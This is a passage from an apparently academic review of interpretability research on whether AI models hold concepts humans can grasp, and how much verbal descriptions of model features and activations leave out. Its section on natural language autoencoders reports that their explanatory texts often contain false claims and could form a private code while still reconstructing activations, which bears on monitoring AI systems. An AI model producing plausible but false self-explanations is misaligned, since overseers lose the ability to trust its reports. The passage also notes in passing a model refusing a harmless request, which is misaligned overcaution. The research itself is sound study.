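Sparse autoencoders also have a bias unrelated to words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using one assumes that features are directions and are rarely active. The autoencoder may miss a concept that takes another form, or break it into pieces. But such a concept can still be an ordinary one. Pierucci and colleagues cite research that found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside language models.

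If supporters of this argument blame biased methods whenever a study finds familiar concepts, no finding could count against them. In a fairer test, researchers would select features by their effect on the model's output, without using labels, and give people plenty of time to study them. Those people would then predict each feature's activity on new inputs, including near misses. If their predictions explained nearly all of the activity, that model could hold few concepts that humans could not grasp.

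Researchers could also train a model on a task that requires a rule people find very hard to describe. Other researchers, who didn't know the rule, would then apply the usual methods to the model. If they reliably marked the planted feature as unexplained, finding no such features in ordinary models would be evidence against alien concepts in those models. If they gave the feature a familiar name instead, there would be much stronger reason to suspect that the methods are biased toward familiar concepts.

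### Whether an untranslatable scheme makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a completely different way of conceptualising the world makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) criticises the idea that people have a conceptual scheme that organises raw, uninterpreted content. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Davidson associates a scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A different scheme would then need a language that nobody could translate into ours. But if we couldn't translate any of it, it is hard to see what evidence we could have that it was a language.

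Partial failures of translation are easier to imagine than total ones, but harder to interpret. Suppose a speaker uses the word we have translated as "fish" for a whale. The word may mean something broader than "fish", or the speaker may have a false belief about whales. We can only decide which by assuming that we and the speaker agree about many other things, so we can never fully separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

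A similar argument applies to models. Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it systematically tracks some regularity and the model uses it. If researchers can say what the regularity is, they have already begun to interpret the representation. If they can't, they need some other reason to think it tracks anything.

The retina study provides such a reason, since the network's accuracy was strong evidence that it detected something related to sex. Researchers can also change a feature and measure the effect, which gives them evidence that a linguist listening to an unknown language doesn't have. Still, the evidence in the retina study depended on a familiar category, the patient's sex. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger against the possibility of a wholly alien model than against that of a model with a few alien features among many familiar ones.

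Translation may also be the wrong test of whether conceptual schemes differ. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that alternative schemes are possible even if no language is untranslatable, and that Davidson's argument rests on an equivocation. Russian colour words show how schemes can differ even when translation is possible. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one. English speakers can translate both easily, although English doesn't require them to make the distinction.

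### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Evidence that different models learn similar representations also seems to count against the idea that models hold concepts humans could not grasp. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If image models come to resemble language models, which learn from human writing, they may also come to share human concepts.

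Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Certain contrastive models there learn embeddings whose dot product is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

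Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that two events occur close together, and *c* is a constant. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5. Pictures and sentences give the same ratio, so both models learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not apply if captions leave out some of what the pictures show.

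To test the hypothesis on real models, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i^{\text{image}}\cap N_i^{\text{text}}|}{10}$$

Here each *N* is a set of ten neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

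### A weaker version based on neighbours

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. Longer embeddings produce more chance similarity. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recomputed the score. If τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a score *s* with a maximum of 1 becomes

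$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and the pair's score on a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

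Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so a picture of a car may match other vehicles because nothing closer is available. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while agreement between two models of the same kind held up much better. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of items, agreement between images and text stayed stable. The models therefore seem to agree about broad categories but not about fine distinctions. Text and audio models showed the same pattern in collections of up to 100,000 recordings.

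The evidence on newer models is mixed. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levels off for recent language models when ability is measured with reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that agreement keeps rising if the captions are clean and informative. They too find that image and language models agree much less than models of the same kind do. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain part of the dispute by ranking measures of agreement from weak to strong. Overlap between neighbours is evidence for one of the weakest kinds of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest.

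### Word meaning learned from images

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested DINOv3, which learns from pictures without captions. They printed each word on 96 background pictures. From each picture's embedding, they subtracted the embedding of a matching picture with the letters scrambled. They then averaged the differences for each word and subtracted the average over all words, which gave one direction per word.

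In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among their ten nearest neighbors, out of 1,560 other words and made-up words. The figure was 55% for a CLIP model, and chance would give about 0.6%. Spelling can't easily explain this, since "germany" and "berlin" look nothing alike. Synonyms were matched much less often, at most 10% of the time, compared with 69–74% for text encoders. In one of the DINOv3 models, more than half of 200 printed names of animals and objects, such as "tiger", also had directions closest to pictures of the thing they named.

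An image model can learn relationships between human concepts without captions. But the Instagram pictures used to train this one probably included writing, such as text on signs and packaging. Gjølbye and colleagues don't know whether the model learned the relationships from that writing or from the scenes around it. People also chose what to photograph and post, so the result is weak evidence about what a model would learn from data that people had not selected.

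### Why agreement between models is not enough

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models can agree on a distinction that people don't understand. The faint pixel patterns are a partial example. People can't see them, but in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned to use patterns that had misled another network.

Even if the Platonic hypothesis is true and good models converge on reality, they might all learn the same non-human concepts, because reality contains regularities that people have never noticed. Similarity between models can also come from their design rather than from anything they learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, using one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction.

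How researchers measure agreement between models can also favour familiar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. After a rotation, the directions from language models approximately match those from vision models. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to part of an image's representation can change which object a vision-language model reports there. This is strong evidence of shared structure, but only for distinctions that already have a word or a class name.

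*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what vision and language models have in common reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgments. This makes it more likely that humans could grasp what the models share, but it is little evidence about what each model represents that the other does not.

Disagreement between models about which things are similar doesn't show that either model has concepts humans couldn't grasp. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, the vision model matches a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches it with cars of the same model. People understand both ways of grouping cars.

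## How much a description leaves out

Even when people can understand what a feature responds to, its label may describe only part of it. The label "pale tail" could be correct without telling a reader how pale the tail must be or whether its shape also matters. There are three ways to measure what a description leaves out. Capacity is the number of different messages that a text of the description's length could carry. Prediction tests whether a reader can tell from the description how the feature will behave on new images. Reconstruction tests whether the representation can be rebuilt from the description. A description can do well on one measure and badly on another.

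### The capacity of a short description

A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits of information, so one word from a list of 10,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3\ \text{bits}$$

A one-word label from a 10,000-word vocabulary carries at most 13.3 bits. Giving each of the 24,576 features in the autoencoders of Stevens and colleagues its own word would take 14.6 bits. In practice a label carries less than the maximum, because naming methods use some words far more often than others. If half of all features get the label "animal" and the rest share the other 9,999 words evenly, the average label carries about 7.6 bits.

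An embedding of 512 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 8,192 bits, which is about as much as 617 words can carry. Many of those bits record differences too small to matter, so a good description would not need to be that long.

Capacity also doesn't measure whether a description is right. For a feature that detects dogs, the wrong label "crane" carries as many bits as "dog". A long enough text can carry anything, including the whole embedding written out as 2,048 hexadecimal digits. A program could rebuild the embedding exactly from those digits, but a person reading them would learn nothing about the picture.

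### Predicting which image activates a feature more

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a judge an explanation of a feature and two new images, and asked which image activates the feature more. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

The features came from sparse autoencoders that the team trained on the patch vectors of two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and learned from one of four image collections: North American birds, a second bird collection called CUB, cars, or ImageNet. For each encoder and collection, the team removed features that were active too often, almost never, or mostly in the background, then picked 1,000 of the rest at random.

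Each feature had five pairs of test images. As measured by the encoder, the two images in a pair were more alike than 99% of random pairs, but the feature was more than six times as strong in one as in the other. The judge therefore couldn't rely on obvious differences between the pictures.

The judge was the model GPT-5.6 Terra. In the text condition, it read one sentence about the feature, which the same model had written after looking at the feature's top-activating images. In the other conditions, it saw those images with heatmaps instead, sometimes along with low-activation images or reconstructions in which the team had weakened or strengthened the feature. The table gives the judge's accuracy for DINOv3 features.

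| Explanation | North American birds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top and low images and reconstructions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

On North American birds, the sentence beat guessing by 12.8 points and the best set of images beat it by 24.8, so the sentence provided only about half of the achievable improvement. On ImageNet it provided about 90%. The pattern was the same for SigLIP 2. On North American birds, text scored 59.8% and the best images scored 69.2%, compared with 71.1% and 73.9% on ImageNet.

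The loss is probably larger for birds and cars than for ImageNet because the distinctions are finer. If both test images show a bird with a fairly pale tail, "pale tail feathers" fits both, so the judge can't choose without knowing how white the tail should be. ImageNet covers many kinds of things, so a feature is more likely to track something with a common name, and a rough description is often enough to tell two images apart.

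The comparison puts text at some disadvantage, because the model wrote each sentence after seeing only the top images. In a smaller test on 200 DINOv3 features from the North American birds, Gu and colleagues also had the model write sentences from the other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Sentence written from the evidence | Evidence shown directly |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
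| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top and low images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Top and low images and reconstructions | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The best images score 10 points higher than the worst sentence. About four of those points come from giving the writer better evidence, and the other six from showing the evidence instead of summarising it. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance, since each figure is based on 1,000 pairs. Another test of 200 features from the same encoder and collection gave 70.6% for top images rather than 63.4%, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the sample.

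In the last row, the reconstructions improved the judge's accuracy when it saw them directly but not when it read a sentence based on them. Gu and colleagues suggest that one concise sentence can't hold the extra detail. The instructions asked for exactly one sentence, so the experiment can't show whether a paragraph would have improved accuracy as much as seeing the reconstructions did.

### Turning a changed feature back into a picture

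Gu and colleagues made the reconstructions in three steps:

1. Encode a picture and find the patches where the feature is strongest, keeping the smallest set (but at least four) that accounts for 80% of its total activation.
2. Change the feature's strength in those patches and leave everything else alone.
3. Pass the result through the encoder's last layer, then through a decoder, a separate network trained to turn patch vectors back into pictures.

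For a patch vector *h* in which the feature has activation *z* and direction *d*, the second step is

$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z\,d$$

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. If *z* is 3, setting γ to 0 subtracts 3*d* and setting it to 2 adds 3*d*. Because the formula adds only the change, any detail the autoencoder fails to capture stays in the picture.

People can see the effect of a change for themselves here, whereas naming by steering relies on a language model to put the effect into words. For one feature, the top-activating and low-activating images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which supports the description "pale tail feathers".

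But the edits are not very reliable. When the team encoded the edited pictures again, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Features of the class token can't go through the decoder, so the team changed the patch features that most affect them, which worked 87.0% of the time. Adding reconstructions to the top and low-activation images raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and collection, but never by more than 1.8 points. Adding ordinary low-activation images to the top images helped much more, raising accuracy by 6.7 points for DINOv3 on North American birds.

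A model judge can't show how much people would lose by reading a sentence instead of looking at the pictures. A birdwatcher might get more out of "white outer tail feathers" than the model did, and someone who has never looked closely at a bird might get less. People may also notice a difference that the model missed, or struggle to compare many images at once. Measuring that loss requires human participants, as in studies that teach people a feature through example images.

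The test also covers only part of what a feature does. When two images have very different activations, a judge can pick the one that activates the feature more without knowing how active the feature is on an ordinary image. Even with the best evidence, the judge chose wrong about a quarter of the time. Those errors could come from the judge, the examples, or features that have no coherent meaning.

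### Rebuilding an activation from text

The third measure is how much of a whole representation a text preserves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to Anthropic's Claude models and several open language models. In that paper, an activation is the full list of numbers a model computes for one token (a word or part of a word) at one layer, rather than the strength of a single feature.

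A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both adapted from the language model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The team therefore began by training both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passage before each token. They then trained the modules together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstructor could recover the activation from its text, whether or not the text was true.

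If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The initial training on summaries typically reached 0.3–0.4, and the joint training raised this to 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of the original variation, so the reconstruction typically misses by √0.3, or about 55%, of the activation's distance from the average.

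Capacity sets a ceiling on this score. If a representation has *d* numbers that vary independently, by equal amounts and with a normal distribution, a standard result in information theory says that a message of *B* bits can explain at most

$$1-2^{-2B/d}$$

If a representation consists of 512 numbers and varies equally in every direction, one word from a list of 10,000 could explain at most 3.5% of its variance, and a sequence of 20 such words at most 51%. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the variation lay in ten directions, one word could explain up to 84%. These limits apply to any code, including one in which the words don't keep their usual meanings.

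The verbaliser and reconstructor might therefore develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewording the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes only slightly reduced the variance explained, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the texts' meaning rather than their exact wording. Condensing the texts to two or three sentences substantially reduced the variance explained.

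### Good reconstructions from false statements

The texts often contain false claims about the passage the language model was reading. For example, one text about a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

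The reconstructor is a weak check on individual claims. Deleting a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

Later work tested how inaccurate a text can be and still produce a good reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained two autoencoders on a small Qwen model, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately implausible statements about each passage. The second scored 0.68, close to the first's 0.70, although nearly all its claims were still implausible at the end of training. Most of the first one's claims were also wrong. A few correct details may have been enough for the reconstructor, or the false statements may have varied with the passage in a way the reconstructor could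 learn.

The same review reports a result from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but choosing one of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, less than a single word can carry. Simple classifiers trained on the activations also categorized them more accurately than the texts did, so the texts left out information that the activations contained.

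*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can single out an activation without describing it. A high fraction of variance explained is therefore good evidence that the text carries information, but much weaker evidence that a reader will find true statements in it.

Part of the problem is the training signal. Suppose one text means that a number in the activation is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and another means that it is 0 half of the time and otherwise equally likely to be −1.41 or 1.41. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the reward is the same even if only one text gives the right set of possibilities.

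*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes rewarding the verbaliser according to the whole range of activations that fit a text. In tests on three families of models, ordinary training made the texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. The new reward kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

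### Image representations in words

No one seems to have published a natural language autoencoder for image or audio representations yet, and the scores for language models may not carry over to them. A language model's activations come from text, so a summary of that text is a natural starting point for describing them. An image encoder's patch vectors hold details such as texture and position, which people don't normally write down.

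The closest work on images covers parts of the process. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) takes the components that vision-language models use to read printed letters and combines them into a single matrix. This matrix turns the vector for any part of a picture into words. It works as soon as the image vectors enter the language model, so the encoder's output already contains information that is easy to put into words. Changing the vectors along the directions this matrix uses made one model describe an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". But the method doesn't rebuild the vectors from the words, so it can't measure what the words omit.

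Another system turns the embedding of a whole picture into fluent text. According to the *Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026), its training aims to preserve the meaning an image shares with the text or image it should match, rather than every detail. As that aim would suggest, the resulting text leaves things out.

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) rebuilds image embeddings from concepts rather than sentences and reports high similarity to the originals. Using captions during training improved the results only slightly. A list of concepts with precise weights can carry far more information than a sentence naming the same concepts, so the high similarity doesn't show that a verbal description would do as well.

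Some information is lost before anyone writes a description. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) tests how well a model can answer questions about a picture from a single embedding. Seven embedding models scored between 28 and 33, while a model that received the full set of image tokens scored 84. The best score among the embedding models was 63 for ordinary photographs, 24 for text in scenes and 15 for documents. One embedding preserved the general scene and layout of a sports photograph but not the name and number on a jersey, so a description based only on that embedding could not have included them.

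### From picture to caption and back

People can see what a caption leaves out by having an image generator draw a new picture from it and comparing that picture with the original. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) compared 150 such pairs in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* and found substantial perceptual degradation in 99.3% and significant structural loss in 91.5%.

The structural measure compares patterns of light and dark at the same positions in both pictures. If the generator draws the right dog slightly too far to the left, the score falls, even though the caption may include everything a reader cares about. Comparing two pictures generated from the same caption would give a useful baseline, because any difference between them comes from the generator alone.

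Small losses add up when a picture is repeatedly described and regenerated from the description. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau linked an image generator and a captioning model so that each one's output fed the other. Varied starting prompts soon led to a few generic kinds of scene, such as atmospheric cityscapes. The same happened with four other generators and four other captioning models, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. In longer runs, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched to another generic scene several hundred rounds later.

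These loops are weak evidence of how much a single caption leaves out. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the kinds of pictures in the models' training data, and those would affect both what the caption leaves out and what the generator adds.

In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 374 museum objects through a single round of description and redrawing. Five vision-language models described each object, an image generator redrew it from the description, and another model named the culture the new picture seemed to come from. That model's answer matched the museum's record for 55–59% of the new pictures, compared with 52% of the original photographs.

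The new pictures were therefore slightly more typical of their culture than the objects themselves. But the models that wrote the descriptions received catalogue information along with the photographs, so some of the cultural cues may not have come from the photographs. The descriptions also got details wrong. One described a figure as facing forward when human readers saw it from behind, and another described visible yellow as gold.

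Jiang and colleagues conclude that descriptions preserve an object's culture but not its individual identity, because the recognising model gave a specific identification for only 0.49% of the new pictures. However, it did so for only 2.67% of the original photographs, and the catalogue confirmed fewer than a third of those identifications. Since the model can hardly ever identify the original object, its failure to identify the new picture is weak evidence that the object's identity was lost. A better test would be to have the model match each new picture to one of several photographs of similar objects.

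Describe-and-Dissect used generated pictures to check its labels for artificial neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) did the same for real neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 (which handles simple patterns such as edges) and V4 (which responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture). Models captioned each neuron's top 15 images, summarised the captions and drew new pictures from the summary. The researchers then used a network trained to imitate the neurons to predict how strongly each would respond, instead of showing the pictures to monkeys.

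For 96.1% of neurons in both areas, the best picture produced a stronger response than 95% of natural images do. Random images that the team shifted, rotated and resized in the same way did so for only 8–9%. The team also described what suppresses the neurons that are normally active. This worked for 97.6% of them in V4, compared with 13.3% for random images, but only 56.6% in V1, compared with 23.5%. As with CoSy, a strong response doesn't show that the text covers everything that affects the neuron.

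### Telling short texts, poor describers and the limits of language apart

A bad score on any of these tests can have several causes. To separate them, an experiment has to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| The text is too short | Its length | Writer, evidence and reader |
| The describer is poor | The writer, or the writer's training | Length, evidence and reader |
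| The reader or image generator is poor | The reader or generator | The text |
| Ordinary language can't express the property | Words or example images | Evidence and reader, with long texts by the best available writers |

When a caption omits details that are easy to describe, the likely cause is a poor describer or too short a text. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 cases in which a stored image was enough to answer a question and replaced the image with a caption. The full answer was still present in 60.8% of cases with captions by GPT-4o-mini and 67.3% with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. The missing details included a loading spinner, seeds in a player's hand and crossed-out dates on a whiteboard. A few more words could have described any of these, but the captioning models may have had no information about which details would matter.

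*CaptionQA* (2025) uses about 50 questions per image, 33,027 in all, so that the result depends less on any one question. A language model answers them from the caption alone. The result still depends on that model's reading comprehension and on the choice of questions.

Comparing long and short texts about the same images shows the effect of length more directly. Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons with similar activity also had similar texts about their top images. In V4, the correlation was 0.36 for both the long captions and the short summaries. In V1, it fell from 0.51 for the captions to 0.23 for the summaries. A vision model's embeddings of the same images reached 0.62 in V1, so most of the loss there seems to come from summarising rather than from putting the images into words. But a better summariser might have chosen more useful details for the same number of words.

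How much a description captures can depend heavily on its writer and reader. In natural language autoencoders, training the two together raised the variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, while the texts kept the same format of short paragraphs. Unless the texts also became much longer, most of this gain came from better use of the available words, whether or not the words were true.

Replacing a model's description with a human one doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues had museum descriptions for 230 of their objects. For 11.74% of these objects, the recogniser identified a culture from the photograph but not from the image redrawn from the museum's description. The figure for the models' descriptions was 9–12%. Curators write to document an object, not to help someone draw it, so this doesn't test how well an expert could describe its appearance.

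None of these experiments isolates the limits of language. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this for their weak results on suppression in V1, which could arise because people rarely write about exact angles and spacings, because the models handle them badly, or because language is too coarse. A simple test could rule out the last explanation for some patterns. The phrase "black and white stripes of equal width, tilted 37 degrees, four per centimetre" is precise enough for a drawing program to follow exactly. If the program's pictures suppressed the neurons and the image generator's did not, the generator would be at fault.

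Gu and colleagues have already compared images with text for the bird features, using the same evidence and the same judge. The remaining test would allow longer descriptions, first a paragraph and then a page, and let the writer revise them after seeing which pairs the judge got wrong. If accuracy on new pairs levelled off well below the 72.9% reached with images, the limits of ordinary language would become a more likely explanation for the gap than a short text or a poor describer.

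## Showing examples and coining new words

When no short description of a feature works, people can look at examples of it, or make up a name for it and learn to use the name. Researchers have tested example images on human participants since 2020. Most tests of made-up names have used language models, so their results apply only partly to images and sound.

### Predicting a unit's response from pictures

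Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared two ways of showing what a unit responds to, where a unit is one channel of a convolutional network, averaged over the whole image. One uses the photographs that activate the unit most. The other uses synthetic images, which software makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. Supporters of synthetic images had argued that they isolate the cause of the response, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside the cause.

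Ten people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit in an image model and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Without any examples, they did little better than chance (50%). In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs.

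For some units, Borowski and colleagues could not work out how participants had found the right answer. People may therefore learn to recognise what a unit responds to even when no one can describe it in words.

The two test photographs came from opposite extremes, which made the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave 323 online participants a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part, and chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images as examples, much the same with photographs as examples, and 60% with no examples.

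A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation as

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

By this measure, photographs helped by about 40 percentage points in the first task but only about 7 in the second. People could often solve the second task without knowing anything about the unit, presumably by guessing that the main object mattered. The supposed advantage of synthetic images didn't appear in either task.

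*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easy task in a much larger study, with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 people. People's accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and larger or more accurate networks were no easier to interpret. For two of the networks, the researchers then chose less extreme test photographs, starting with ones that still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs did. People's accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance.

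The unit probably responded to the same thing in the most extreme pictures as in the others, because its activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming separate groups. Participants had learned what an extreme case looks like, but not how to judge more ordinary ones. Showing them examples from the whole range might help, though this study always used the most extreme ones.

Later work supports showing contrasting examples as well. In the bird tests by Gu and colleagues, low-activation images helped the model that acted as judge. Ogata and colleagues found that image encoders had trouble with concepts defined by negative examples when they relied on visual similarity alone. A picture can closely resemble the examples but lack the property that defines the concept.

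### The argument for new words

Looking at 18 pictures every time a feature comes up is slow, and nobody can put the pictures in a sentence. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing words instead:

1. Humans and machines have different concepts. Even when they seem to have one in common, such as positive sentiment, they probably apply it differently.
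2. Understanding and controlling a machine is therefore a communication problem. People need to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own.
3. Existing words are poorly suited to this. A familiar word brings its human meaning with it, and a long description is awkward to repeat or combine with other words.
4. A useful word has a moderate level of detail. "Thing" covers too much to be informative, while hardly anyone needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table.
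5. New words, or neologisms, can have the right level of detail and still fit into ordinary sentences. People should therefore develop them.

The third step is the weakest. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but object that the description could be long and cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time one comes up. They are therefore arguing that new words are convenient, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

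Convenience can still matter a great deal. Chess players call an attack on two pieces at once a "fork". The definition is short, but an analysis that repeated it every time would be tedious to read. If a feature takes a page to describe, people may be unable to reason about it alongside other features until it has a name.

### Training a new word into a language model

A made-up word initially means little to a model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation performance on average. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim therefore train the word's meaning into the model:

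1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers, *E*, which the model looks up whenever the word appears.
2. Write prompts *x* that contain the word. Pair each with a preferred response *y*⁺, which has the intended property, and a rejected response *y*⁻, which lacks it.
3. Adjust *E* to make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, and leave every other number in the model alone.

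In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y^{+},y^{-})\big]$$

where the loss 𝓛 falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly. Since only *E* changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The first experiment trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". On new questions, Google's Gemma model never met the length requirements with "ensure" but met them much more often with the new word.

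The second trained a word for variety, using responses that a stronger model wrote to differ from its earlier ones. In the test, the model Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Guessing at random finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries found the number only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its success rate rose substantially.

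Those two words convey human concepts to a model. A third was meant to convey a model's concept to people. The team had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave its responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for something "extremely" good in this new sense, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused to give one, and the responses it scored lowest were often refusals. People can therefore learn something about the model's standards by using the word and reading the results.

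### Asking a model what its new word means

A quicker way might be to ask the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple properties into a small Gemma model, then asked it for synonyms and longer descriptions. To check an answer, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The score is the share of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples that the prompt closes:

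$$\frac{\text{score with the prompt}-\text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{normal score}}$$

If the model normally writes 43 sentences and the training examples have one, a prompt that produces 22 sentences closes half the gap. The table gives four of the seven properties and the overall average.

| Property | New word | Model's long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
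| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
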